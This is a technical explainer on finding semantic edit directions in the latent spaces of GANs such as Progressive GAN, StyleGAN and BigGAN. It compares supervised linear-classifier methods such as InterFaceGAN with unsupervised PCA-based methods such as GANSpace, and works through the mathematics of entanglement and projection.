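# Finding semantic directions in GAN latent spaces: supervised and unsupervised methods compared

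## Latent codes and what makes a direction semantic

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that produces new images resembling those in a training set. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014, using two neural networks. The generator, G, turns a vector of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image from either the training set or the generator and estimates how likely it is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the average of log D(x) over training images x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random codes z, and adjusts the generator's weights to lower the same sum. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) explain in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* that the discriminator is usually of no further use once training ends.

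After training, the generator is a fixed function from codes to images. Training only pushes it to produce images that pass as real, without assigning age to one coordinate or hair colour to another. The space of codes still has some order. Nearby codes give similar images, and moving a code along certain straight lines changes mostly one recognisable thing, such as which way a head faces. Researchers have proposed several ways of finding these lines, most of them between 2019 and 2021, with different criteria for a good direction.

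### How the code enters the generator

In the oldest arrangement, the code enters the generator only at the first layer. Progressive GAN, introduced by Karras, Aila and colleagues, works this way. It takes its code from a 512-dimensional hypersphere, the set of all vectors of one fixed length. The first layer turns that vector into 512 feature maps, each a 4 × 4 grid of numbers that record how strongly a learned pattern occurs at each position. Later layers repeatedly double the resolution until the image measures 1024 × 1024 pixels. The code's influence on fine detail therefore has to pass through all the earlier layers.

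*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) presents BigGAN, which was trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. BigGAN splits the latent code into chunks of 20 numbers and feeds them in at different depths of the network. The first layer gets one chunk, and each later block of layers gets another, joined to a vector that represents the class of object wanted. Inside the block, a linear map turns the joined vector into a gain and a bias for each feature map. The length of the code therefore depends on the number of blocks: 120 numbers for 128-pixel images, 140 for 256 and 160 for 512. A deeper variant, BigGAN-deep, instead sends the whole 128-number code to every block.

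This affects how an editor can target a single layer. In BigGAN, changing one chunk amounts to a layer-wise edit because only one block receives that chunk. In BigGAN-deep, the editor has to change only the copy of the code that goes to one block. Progressive GAN has no such copies, so an editor can't target one layer by changing the code.

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which starts synthesis from a grid that is the same for every image instead of from the code. The code acts only by rescaling feature maps at each layer. Separate noise inputs add random values pixel by pixel and control details such as the exact placement of hairs, so keeping the noise fixed isolates the effect of an edit.

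### StyleGAN's chain from Z to W to the style parameters

StyleGAN generates an image from a random 512-dimensional vector z in the input space Z, normally drawn from a Gaussian distribution. An eight-layer mapping network converts z into a second 512-dimensional vector, w, in the space W. At each layer of the generator, a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) converts w into that layer's style parameters.

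In the original StyleGAN, each layer normalizes every feature map to zero mean and unit variance, then multiplies it by one style parameter and adds another. StyleGAN2, introduced in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine et al., 2019), keeps only the multiplier and applies it to the weights of the convolution that takes the map as input, giving w′ = s · w, where w here is a convolution weight and s is the style parameter of the incoming map. Demodulation then divides the weights that feed each output map by the square root of the sum of their squares. Doubling every s in a layer with demodulation would therefore change almost nothing, because the output depends almost entirely on the sizes of the style parameters relative to each other.

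The style parameters of all layers together form a space called StyleSpace, or S, which *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) studied in detail. People who edit images also use W+, where each layer receives a separate w. For a StyleGAN2 that makes 1024-pixel images, the sizes are as follows.

| Space | Dimensions | What a point in it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | one random draw |
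| W | 512 | one output of the mapping network, shared by all layers |
| W+ | 9216 | 18 vectors of 512 numbers, one per layer |
| S | 9088 | 6048 parameters that scale feature maps, plus 3040 in the layers that convert feature maps to colours |

S is a little smaller than W+ because the late layers have few feature maps, whereas W+ spends 512 numbers on every layer regardless.

The two steps of the chain behave differently under editing. The step from W to S is affine, so adding a given vector to w changes the style parameters by the same vector for every starting w. If s = Aw + b, then moving w by αn moves s by αAn. The step from Z to W is nonlinear, so adding the same vector to two different codes in Z can move w in two different directions, and a straight line in Z becomes a curve in W. W has 512 dimensions and S has 9088, so W can reach only a small part of S, and a typical step in W shifts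 style parameters in all layers at once. An edit to a single style channel, which is one dimension of S, will usually have no counterpart in W.

StyleGAN adds a mapping network to reduce entanglement, which Karras and colleagues argued in the StyleGAN paper that Z cannot fully avoid. Suppose the training set has short-haired and long-haired women but no long-haired men. The codes in Z have a fixed distribution, and the generator must turn almost all of them into plausible images, so no region of Z can be left over for the missing combination. The mapping from Z to image features has to bend until that region disappears, so a straight line for hair length will at some point start to change gender. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can undo part of the bending. Karras and colleagues only conjectured that training would push it to do so, but the disentanglement scores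 that Wu and colleagues later computed were higher for W than for Z, and higher still for S.

### The edit rule and where it comes from

Nearly every method compared here ends in the same formula:

z′ = z + αn

Here z is the starting code, n is the direction, α is a number that sets how far to move, and z′ is the code of the edited image. The direction is normally scaled to a unit vector (length 1), so α alone measures distance. The rule works the same way in W, W+ or S, with w or s in place of z. It applies directly only to images that the generator made. To edit a photograph, we must first find a code that reproduces it, a problem known as GAN inversion. *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for doing this.

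The rule goes back to an experiment in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015). Their generator, DCGAN, made 64×64-pixel images from codes of 100 numbers. Shortly before, work on word representations had shown that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Radford and colleagues tried the same arithmetic on the codes of faces. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) explains that the code for a man with glasses, minus the code for a man without glasses, plus the code for a woman without glasses, gives a woman with glasses.

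The results were unstable when each term was the code of a single face, but became consistent when each term was the average of three faces' codes. Two men who differ in their glasses also differ in hair, pose, lighting and other features, and subtracting one code from the other keeps all of those differences. Averaging keeps what the three faces share and shrinks the rest. If the unshared parts are independent of one another, averaging three faces cuts their variance to a third.

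The sum is the edit rule with its terms reordered. If d is the average code of the men with glasses minus the average code of the men without, then n is d divided by its length, α is that length, and z is the woman's code. Radford and colleagues edited head pose in this way, building a "turn" vector from averaged faces looking left and right and adding varying amounts of it to random samples. *GANspection* (2019) found that the arithmetic also worked on Progressive GAN, a newer model, for smiling and for brown or curly hair. The evidence in both papers is pictures, and neither measured what else had changed in the face.

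### Three claims in one

To call n "the eyeglasses direction" is to make three claims, any of which can be false while the other two are true.

A semantic direction n should meet three conditions. First, the attribute should change in the intended way as α grows. If f is a classifier for glasses, for example, f(G(z + αn)) should rise with α. Second, the scores for other attributes, such as age, gender and smiling, should barely change. Third, both conditions should hold from any starting code z, not just for the handful of faces someone tried.

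A vector that changes nothing is perfectly selective and general, but useless. StyleGAN provides an example of the opposite problem, an effect without selectivity. In the original paper's style-mixing experiments, Karras and colleagues copied the styles of some layers from one face to another. Copying the coarse layers, at 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 resolution, transferred eyeglasses, but also pose, general hair style and face shape. Copying the fine layers transferred mainly colours and small-scale texture. An edit that adds glasses to these faces therefore probably has to act on the early, coarse layers, where it can also cause the largest unintended changes.

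A face that already wears glasses cannot gain a pair, so in the test for generality, "any starting code" has to mean any code that lacks the attribute and that the generator might plausibly draw. Radford's glasses sum shows little about generality because every test image was close to one averaged woman. The turn vector worked on random samples, which is better evidence of generality.

Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 with a penalty that favours generators in which a step of fixed size in W changes the image by a fixed amount. This makes the size of an edit's effect more consistent across starting codes, but it doesn't affect whether the edit changes a recognisable attribute, such as whether a face has glasses.

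### Adding eyeglasses to a face

In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) ran the fullest early test of a glasses direction. They used a linear classifier trained on labelled codes to search the 512-dimensional Z of Progressive GAN for five directions, one each for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses.

The direction did well on effect. Moving a code along it added glasses to one face after another, even though few of the faces this generator makes at random have them.

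The glasses direction failed on selectivity, and its cosines with other directions show this without any images. The cosine of the angle between two unit vectors is their dot product, the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size, so a much larger value needs an explanation. The glasses direction had cosines of −0.05 with smile and −0.04 with pose, about what chance would give, but 0.38 with age and 0.52 with gender (positive towards male).

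Moving the code one unit along the glasses direction also moves it 0.52 units along the gender direction. If scores depend linearly on position, an edit that adds glasses must also make the face more male and older, and the pictures showed both changes.

Covariance is another way to describe the same relationship. It is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, and it is positive when they tend to rise together. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Shen and colleagues showed that when codes are isotropic (spread equally in all directions) and scores are linear in the code, the covariance of two attribute scores is proportional to the cosine between their directions, so the correlation equals the cosine. When they checked this on 500,000 generated faces, the glasses score correlated at 0.35 with age and 0.47 with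 gender, and the cosines were 0.38 and 0.52. These values are close enough to suggest that the assumption of linearity is roughly right for this model. The correlation probably comes from the training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often than other people do.

Projection can keep an edit to one attribute from changing another. To add glasses without changing gender, one subtracts from the glasses direction n₁ the part that lies along the gender direction n₂. The result, n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂, is perpendicular to the gender direction. To keep two attributes unchanged, one subtracts the part that lies in the plane of both their directions. In the example faces that Shen and colleagues show, the corrected direction adds glasses without changing age or gender. With the published cosines, removing the age and gender components leaves about 84 per cent of the glasses direction's original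 length.

Two directions with a cosine near zero can still be entangled. In StyleGAN's W space, the same group found an age direction that also added glasses, even though it was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction. Projecting out the glasses direction therefore changed the age direction very little and did not fix the problem. Perpendicular directions control separate attributes only to the extent that attributes vary linearly in the latent space.

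The main problem for generality is that a direction may work for every starting code but only over a limited range of α. A random code has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lying more than 5 units from the boundary between having an attribute and lacking it. Moving a code well beyond that distance gives the generator an input unlike any it was trained on. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with gender, where small moves preserve the person's identity and large ones produce a different person. There is no reason to expect glasses to behave differently.

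### Labels before the search, names after it

Shen and colleagues used supervision before the search. An attribute classifier, trained on photographs that people had labelled, scored the generated faces for glasses, and those scores defined the target of the search. Vector arithmetic also uses supervision before the search, even though that supervision consists of someone picking out three faces with glasses and three without.

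The alternative is to choose directions by some mathematical property and then examine what they do. Often these directions are eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks but does not turn, and its eigenvalue is the factor of stretching. The covariance matrix of a set of codes contains the covariance of every pair of coordinates. Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the codes vary most, and the eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. This does not help with the Gaussian codes of Z, which have the same variance in every direction, so every direction is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Unsupervised methods therefore have to use structure in W, in the activations of the generator's layers, or in the generator's weights.

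In unsupervised methods, only the search is unsupervised. An attribute is something that a person or a classifier can judge, and neither the latent codes nor the weights contain that judgement. After the search returns a direction, someone has to move codes along it, look at the images, and name what changed, such as eyeglasses. Wu and colleagues criticize the unsupervised methods of 2020 because users must go through many candidate directions by hand to find the meaningful ones. This applies to principal components, factorized weights, and directions trained to be distinguishable from one another. Linear classifiers need supervision before the search. Single style channels can be identified using example images that define the target or by a person who inspects the candidates, and Wu and colleagues used both approaches.

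Whether labels come before or after the search affects what can go wrong. A search that starts from labels will return some direction for each labeled attribute, such as glasses, but it can't look for attributes that nobody labeled. If glasses and age are linked in the generated faces, the glasses direction may also change age. A search without labels may find changes that no label set includes, but it may never find a direction for glasses. Naming a direction afterwards is also a judgement, based on however many images the person was willing to inspect. Wu and colleagues counted how many of their most localized style channels did something meaningful, and acknowledged that the count was subjective.

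## Directions from attribute classifiers and linear boundaries

Shen and colleagues found their glasses direction with InterFaceGAN, a procedure that turns an image classifier into a direction in latent space. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) then extended the analysis of StyleGAN and compared the results with the training photographs.

The procedure assumes that, for any yes-or-no attribute, a flat boundary (a hyperplane) in latent space separates the codes whose images have the attribute from those whose images lack it. The hyperplane is the set of points z where n·z + b = 0 for some fixed vector n and number b. The normal vector n is perpendicular to the hyperplane, so moving along n is the shortest way across.

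### From scored faces to a direction

The procedure starts with an attribute classifier. Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image-recognition network, on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with attribute annotations. The network classifies each face by smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, with two options for each, so "age" means young or old, not a number of years. It also locates the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. The researchers used these points to work out which way the head was turned, recording only left or right.

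They then generated 500,000 faces from random codes, shrank them from 1024 to 224 pixels a side and scored them all. For each attribute, they sorted the faces by score and kept the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest, 2 per cent at each end. They dropped the middle because the classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones when the attribute is age.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) then looks for the hyperplane with the widest gap between the two classes, with a penalty for points on the wrong side. Its inputs are the 512-number codes of 14,000 of the selected faces, each labeled "high" or "low", and not the images themselves. The direction n is the normal of this hyperplane, scaled to length 1. The offset b is needed to classify codes but does not appear in the edit rule z′ = z + αn.

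People can also supply the labels. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, trained an SVM on them in the same way, and got a "quality" direction. Moving their example faces along it fixed visible defects.

### What the accuracy figures can show

Shen and colleagues tested each boundary on 6,000 held-out extreme faces, half with high scores and half with low scores. On Progressive GAN, the five boundaries classified between 95.6 and 100 per cent of these faces correctly. Accuracy fell to between 75.3 and 90.3 per cent on all the samples, which included ambiguous faces. Shen and colleagues took both results as evidence that a hyperplane separates each attribute well.

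The first set is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any sensible boundary does well on extremes. Suppose the classifier's score and the position n·z are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6, and we label each face by whether its score is above average. The sign of n·z matches the label for about 70 per cent of all faces, but for about 96 per cent of those with scores in the top and bottom 2 per cent. Position along n explains only 36 per cent of the variance in the score (0.6 squared), so high accuracy on extremes is compatible with a fairly loose linear relationship.

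Running the same calculation backwards from the full-sample figures gives a correlation of about 0.71 for the worst attribute and 0.95 for the best, or roughly half and nine tenths of the variance. The conversion is rough because it assumes that each attribute splits the faces evenly. Still, the hyperplane seems to describe some attributes well and others only moderately well.

The drop may occur because the classifier mislabels ambiguous faces, which is the explanation Shen and colleagues prefer, or because the true boundary bends. The Progressive GAN figures are consistent with both explanations. StyleGAN offers a better test because each of its faces has one code in Z and another in W. The face gets the same label either way, so labelling errors should lower the accuracy in both spaces. Shen and colleagues found that linear boundaries separated the codes much better in W than in Z. Labelling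 errors can't easily explain that difference, so the boundaries are probably straighter in W, as Karras and colleagues conjectured when they added the mapping network.

Full-sample accuracy can't show that the eyeglasses boundary does better than always answering "no glasses", because so few of the generated faces wear them. Shen and colleagues describe faces with glasses as "really rare" in Progressive GAN's output, and generated as many as 500,000 images partly to get enough of them, but they don't report the proportion. If one face in twenty wears glasses, always answering "no glasses" is right 95 per cent of the time, which is higher than every full-sample figure in their results. Even at one in ten, it would be right 90 per cent of the time. The accuracy on extremes is more useful here, since that test set is evenly split and a constant answer would score 50 per cent.

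Rarity also affects the training set. If fewer than 2 per cent of faces wear glasses, the 10,000 highest-scoring faces must include some without glasses. The 10,000 lowest-scoring faces are not extreme examples, because all faces without glasses lack them equally. Averaging the accuracy on faces with glasses and the accuracy on faces without them would have shown how good the boundary is.

### Why the cosines match the correlations

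For isotropic codes, the match between cosines and correlations takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose each score is linear in the code, so that s₁ = λ₁ n₁·z and s₂ = λ₂ n₂·z, where n₁ and n₂ have length 1 and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive numbers that set how fast each score rises. The codes in Z have mean zero and the identity matrix as their covariance, so E[zzᵀ] = I. Then:

Cov(s₁, s₂) = λ₁λ₂ n₁ᵀ E[zzᵀ] n₂ = λ₁λ₂ (n₁·n₂)

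The same argument gives variances of λ₁² and λ₂². Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations cancels the λs and leaves n₁·n₂, the cosine of the angle between n₁ and n₂. The argument uses the isotropy of Z only once, to replace E[zzᵀ] with the identity.

For Progressive GAN, the three pairs of attributes with a substantial link compare as follows.

| Pair | Cosine of the two normals | Correlation of the two scores |
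|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Each correlation is a little below its cosine. One likely reason is that a classifier's output levels off near "certainly yes" and "certainly no" instead of rising linearly with n·z. In the extreme case, where each score is either yes or no and switches at n·z = 0, a cosine of 0.49 gives a correlation of (2/π) arcsin 0.49, or about 0.33. The published 0.42 lies between that and the 0.49 that a linear response would give. Random errors in the scores would also lower the correlations. The close match between correlations and cosines therefore supports the idea that each score depends mostly on position along its own normal, but it is weaker evidence that the score rises at a constant rate.

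To trace these links to the training photographs, Shen and colleagues ran their classifier on CelebA-HQ, the set used to train Progressive GAN. The correlations were very close to those in the generated faces. StyleGAN was trained on a different set, FFHQ. Smile and gender are correlated in FFHQ but not in CelebA-HQ, and they are also correlated in StyleGAN's faces.

### Removing one attribute from another's direction

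We can use the cosine between two directions to predict how much an edit along one will change the other attribute, and to correct for that change. For example, the age direction n₁ and the gender direction n₂ have a cosine of 0.49, so moving one unit along n₁ raises the age score by λ₁ and the gender score by 0.49λ₂. Subtracting the gender component gives n₁ − 0.49n₂, which is perpendicular to n₂. Its length is √(1 − 0.49²) ≈ 0.87, so we divide by 0.87 to restore unit length.

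Moving one unit along this new vector leaves the gender score unchanged and changes the age score by (1 − 0.49²)/0.87 times λ₁, which is 0.87λ₁. The correction therefore reduces the effect on age by 13 per cent, and an editor can offset this by taking steps 15 per cent longer. No other direction perpendicular to n₂ has a larger effect on age. The reduction grows steeply with the cosine, and at 0.9 less than half of the effect would remain.

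When two attributes are related, an edit can hold both fixed by subtracting the edit direction's projection onto the plane spanned by their directions. For glasses, the published cosines give a subtraction of 0.44 times the gender direction and 0.16 times the age direction. Subtracting the projection onto each direction separately, 0.52 times gender and 0.38 times age, removes too much gender because the age direction also contains some gender. The result has a dot product of −0.19 with the gender direction, so the edited faces would become more female.

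All of this follows from the linear model, and the images from Progressive GAN support it. In the paper's examples, ageing a woman along the original direction also makes her look like a man, while the corrected direction ages her without that change.

### Age and eyeglasses in W

The correction fails in W, where the boundaries fit best, because nearly all the normals there are already perpendicular to one another. Shen and colleagues found that the age direction, which also adds glasses, raised the glasses score by 0.20 on average.

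A linear score could not behave this way. If the glasses score were λ n_g·w + c, where n_g is the glasses normal and λ and c are constants, then moving w by α along the age normal n_a would change the score by αλ(n_g·n_a). With n_g·n_a near zero, the change would be near zero for every face and any α. So either the glasses score is nonlinear somewhere along the path, or the normal the SVM found is not the direction in which the score rises fastest.

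Shen and colleagues suggest that W is "over-disentangled", meaning that it may encode a frequent combination in the photographs, such as a man with glasses, as a style of its own. This could be a form of bending, because the effect of such a style would depend on the face's other features. However, the term "over-disentangled" describes the observation more than it explains it. Shen and colleagues also say that a non-linear method might handle long moves better, since theirs depends on a linear assumption.

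Testing different step lengths would help distinguish the two explanations. If the score is smooth and its average slope along the age direction is zero, halving a short step should cut the average side effect to about a quarter. If the SVM's normal is a poor estimate, halving the step should only halve the side effect.

There are two ways around the problem. The first is to go back to Z, where the same StyleGAN's age and glasses directions are not perpendicular, so projection can remove the overlap between them. In the paper's examples, the corrected age direction in Z aged a face without adding glasses, although long moves in Z disturb hair length and face shape more than long moves in W do.

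The second is a layer-wise edit. Shen and colleagues found that the glasses direction acts almost entirely through the first four of StyleGAN's 18 layers, while the age direction also has a good part of its effect in the next four. Applying the age edit only to those later layers should therefore leave glasses mostly untouched, though age will also change less.

### Class means and classifier normals

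Without training a classifier, one could subtract the average code of the faces without glasses from the average code of the faces with them, as Radford and colleagues did with three faces in each group. Whether this gives the same direction as the classifier depends on how the codes are distributed.

Let the codes w follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let the score be s = g·w. The vector g is the gradient of the score, the direction in which it rises fastest. Among all codes with a given score s, the average code is

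μ + Σg (s − s̄) / (gᵀΣg)

where s̄ is the average score. Everything after μ is the vector Σg multiplied by a number. If we choose two groups by their scores alone, such as the 10,000 highest and the 10,000 lowest, the difference between their average codes must therefore point along Σg. A classifier that recovers the true boundary has g as its normal.

In Z, Σ is the identity matrix, so Σg = g and both methods estimate the same direction. They differ only in how much chance affects them, which depends strongly on sample size. If the score is exactly linear, the average codes of the top and bottom 2 per cent lie about 4.8 units apart along g. With three faces in each group, chance adds a difference of about 18 units, spread over the other dimensions of a 512-dimensional space, and the estimated direction has a cosine of only about 0.25 with g. With 10,000 faces in each group, the chance difference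 shrinks to about 0.3 units and the cosine exceeds 0.99. Radford's three-face averages produced recognisable pictures but estimated the direction only very roughly.

In W, Σ is not the identity, and the two methods give different directions. In a two-dimensional example, codes have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. One attribute has the gradient (1, 1) and another has the gradient (1, −1), both scaled to length 1. The gradients are perpendicular, so an edit along the first does not change the second attribute's score. But the two scores have a correlation of 0.6, because both rise along the first axis, where codes vary most. The difference of class means for the first attribute points along (4, 1), and moving in that direction raises the second score by 0.6 for each 1.0 increase in the first.

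Cosines in W no longer match the correlations in the photographs, which Shen and colleagues took as a sign of over-disentanglement. In the example, the cosine is 0 and the correlation is 0.6, even though every score is perfectly linear. The proof that the two numbers are equal doesn't apply when the codes aren't isotropic, so the mismatch needs no special explanation, although the glasses that appear with age do.

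Neuroscientists encountered the same distinction earlier in recordings of brain activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) separated the filter, the weights that best extract a signal from many sensors, from the pattern, which describes how the signal appears in those sensors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) restates their result that multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern, up to scale. For linear discriminant analysis, a classical method of separating two classes, the filter is Σ⁻¹ times the difference of class means. In latent space, the classifier normal corresponds to the filter and the difference of class means to the pattern.

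Their warning applies differently to GANs. In a brain scan, the signal causes the sensor readings, and a filter may give weight to a sensor that contains only noise, because subtracting that noise cleans up the others. In a GAN, the code causes the image, so the gradient of the score is the right quantity for predicting what an edit will do, provided that the classifier has estimated it well. Moving along the pattern, Σg, however, raises the score by a given amount with the smallest change relative to how much codes normally vary. The resulting code is therefore the most likely to be one the generator handles well, but the move also changes correlated attributes.

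The best vector to project out also depends on the purpose. An edit meant to leave gender unchanged must be perpendicular to the gradient of the gender score, which is the filter. Removing all linear information about gender from a set of codes is a different task. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows, for the internal activations of neural networks, that a second linear classifier can still recover information after the filter is projected out, but not after the pattern is projected out.

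An SVM can give either kind of direction, depending on how strongly it penalizes errors. With a weak penalty, all the training points fall inside the margin and count equally, so for two classes of equal size the normal becomes the difference of class means. With a strong penalty, only the points nearest the boundary count. The SVM direction in W therefore depends partly on this setting. If the age normal of Shen and colleagues were close to the pattern, moving along it would add glasses simply because older people in the photographs wear them more often. However, their near-zero cosines are evidence against this explanation, since the patterns of correlated attributes are usually far from perpendicular (their cosine is 0.88 in the example above). Nonlinearity in the score is probably part of the explanation.

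### Training the direction on the edited images

Training an SVM does not test how its direction changes an image. Two other methods from 2019 use the edited image during training to adjust the direction until the edit has the intended effect.

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, wanted to know what makes a picture memorable, a property that people can measure but not easily describe. They used BigGAN as the generator and MemNet, a network that predicts how well people will remember an image, as the source of scores. Their training chooses the direction θ that minimises the average of

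(A(G(z + αθ)) − (A(G(z)) + α))²

where A is MemNet's score. A step of size α should thus raise the score by exactly α. They trained on 400,000 random codes, each with a random α between −0.5 and 0.5 and a random class of object.

On test images, the score rose by 0.68 for each unit of α, where the ideal is 1. The researchers also tested the edits on people, which few papers on latent directions do. Online workers watched a stream of images and pressed a key when one repeated. The fitted effect implies that the odds of recognising a repeat roughly doubled from the least to the most memorable version of an image.

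The memorability direction in *GANalyze* changes several attributes at once. As α rose, objects grew larger, moved towards the centre and became rounder, and pictures became brighter and more colourful. This suited the paper's aim of discovering which visible changes make up memorability. But the loss has no term that penalises side effects, so the same method applied to glasses could also make the face older. *GANalyze* also combines all the changes into a single direction. *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) trained several different directions for the same score and, in its own comparison, reported a slope of 0.90 for memorability, against 0.52 for *GANalyze*.

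Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, found directions without a scorer. They altered a generated image with an operation such as zooming, shifting or brightening, then trained a direction w so that G(z + αw) matched the altered image as closely as possible, pixel by pixel. This removes the need for labels but limits the method to changes that can be written as pixel operations, and no simple operation adds glasses to a face.

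To test whether linear edits are enough, Jahanian and colleagues also trained non-linear paths, in which a neural network chooses each small step from the current position. They found that straight lines did just as well. This supports linear edits for camera movement and colour, though not necessarily for age or glasses. The directions did not work equally well on every subject. One shared direction for redness recoloured a jellyfish but left a goldfinch yellow, and another turned red sports cars blue but not fire engines. The researchers suspect that the training photographs limit these edits, since nearly all fire engines in them are red.

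### Linear classifiers in recent work

Researchers still use linear models to find GAN directions, and have mainly changed the labels. *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space* (2025) replaces the young-or-old boundary with a regression. It finds a code in StyleGAN2's W for each of a set of real photographs of people of known age, then fits a linear support vector regression, the SVM's counterpart for predicting a number, to the ages in years. The regression's weight vector gives the direction. This method uses the middle-aged faces that InterFaceGAN discards, and it doesn't depend on a classifier's estimate of who looks old. The paper acknowledges that it also introduces a new difficulty, because a code reflects how old a face looks, which may not match the person's age or vary linearly with it.

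*EEGFaceSem* (2026) derives its labels from one person's EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp. A linear discriminant trained on these recordings separates responses to faces with a wanted attribute, such as blond hair, from responses to other faces. A linear regression then predicts the discriminant's output from the Progressive GAN codes, and its weight vector becomes the direction. Because these codes are isotropic, the regression weights and the difference of class means should agree apart from noise. But the labels are so noisy that this noise may matter a good deal, and the paper presents the edit only as a proof of concept.

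The same tools are also used in other kinds of generator. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) applies SVM normals, an approach it credits to GAN editing, to the vectors that represent a person's identity in a text-to-image model. It also computes the difference of class means and treats the two directions as complementary, which makes sense in a space not designed to be isotropic. It chooses the sign of the SVM direction so that a small step raises the classifier's score on held-out data.

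*Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) comes closest to the problem of age and glasses. It edits facial action units, the standard codes for movements of individual facial muscles, in the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder, which generates images by removing noise step by step. As in InterFaceGAN, the weights of a linear predictor serve as the direction, but the predictor for each action unit is conditioned on the others to reduce leakage between them. Because conditioning uses the labels during the fit, it could in principle help even when two normals are already perpendicular. Projection after the fit would change nothing in that case, since it removes only the overlap measured by the cosine between the normals.

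## Directions from the principal components of sampled codes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. These directions, called principal components, are the eigenvectors of the points' covariance matrix, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. Each therefore has the largest variance of any direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. The calculation uses no labels or images.

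*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) applies PCA to trained GANs. It selects directions along which the sampled codes, or the features the generator computes from them, vary a lot.

### Why PCA works in W but not in Z

Z is isotropic, so no direction in it has more variance than any other. PCA on samples from Z will still return 512 components. With a million samples, their measured variances would range from about 0.96 to 1.05 by chance, and another million samples would give a different set of axes.

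The mapping network stretches codes more in some directions than in others. If it were a linear map, w = Mz, the covariance of w would be MMᵀ, and the first principal component would be the direction in which M stretches codes most. The real network is nonlinear, so the stretching varies across the space, and PCA over all of W averages over these differences.

Härkönen and colleagues report the share of total variance that the largest components account for in the StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ faces. The last column gives the share that the same number of components would account for if W were isotropic.

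| Components kept, out of 512 | Share of variance in W | Share if W were isotropic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 20% |
| 200 | 92.5% | 39% |
| 400 | 98.5% | 78% |

### From a million samples to an edit

For StyleGAN, the method draws one million random codes z, passes each through the mapping network to get w, and runs PCA on the results. The components become the columns of a matrix V, and the edit is

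w′ = w + Vx

where x is a list of slider settings, all zero until the user moves one. Moving a single slider gives the familiar edit rule, with that component as the direction n. The sliders are marked in standard deviations of the sampled codes. Härkönen and colleagues report a running time of about two minutes on a fairly powerful desktop computer. The speed comes from using only the mapping network, whereas InterFaceGAN has to generate and score 500,000 faces.

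BigGAN has no mapping network and no W. Härkönen and colleagues therefore ran PCA on the output of the first linear layer of BigGAN-deep, the first place where the distribution stops being isotropic. Each random code zⱼ gives an output yⱼ, and projecting yⱼ onto the components gives its coordinates, xⱼ = Vᵀ(yⱼ − μ), where μ is the average output. But these components are directions among the layer's outputs, and an editor needs directions in Z. To carry component k back, the method draws a new set of random codes and finds the vector uₖ that best predicts them from their k-th coordinates, xⱼᵏ, by least squares:

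uₖ = arg min Σⱼ ‖uₖxⱼᵏ − zⱼ‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives uₖ = Σⱼ xⱼᵏzⱼ / Σⱼ (xⱼᵏ)². This is a sum of codes weighted by their PCA coordinates, so codes with positive coordinates are added and those with negative coordinates are subtracted. It resembles subtracting one class mean from another, with a PCA coordinate in place of an attribute score. The edit is z′ = z + Ux, where the columns of U are the vectors uₖ. The procedure takes about an hour and a half.

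The regression does not force the uₖ to be perpendicular. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) objects that perpendicular directions capture a wider range of effects. But if the layer is linear and the codes are isotropic, the uₖ should be perpendicular apart from sampling error, because they match the directions that factorizing the layer's weights would give. The objection should therefore matter mainly when someone runs PCA deeper in the network. Härkönen and colleagues found that later layers of BigGAN gave less useful controls. In StyleGAN, too, components of W worked better than components of the feature maps carried back to W.

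### What the components contain

Härkönen and colleagues number the components from 0. In the StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, component 0 changes mainly gender, component 1 turns the head and changes gender, and component 2 changes head rotation, age, gender and background together. In every model they examined, only about the first 20 components make large changes to geometry and viewpoint. Later components change appearance, background and details but not layout.

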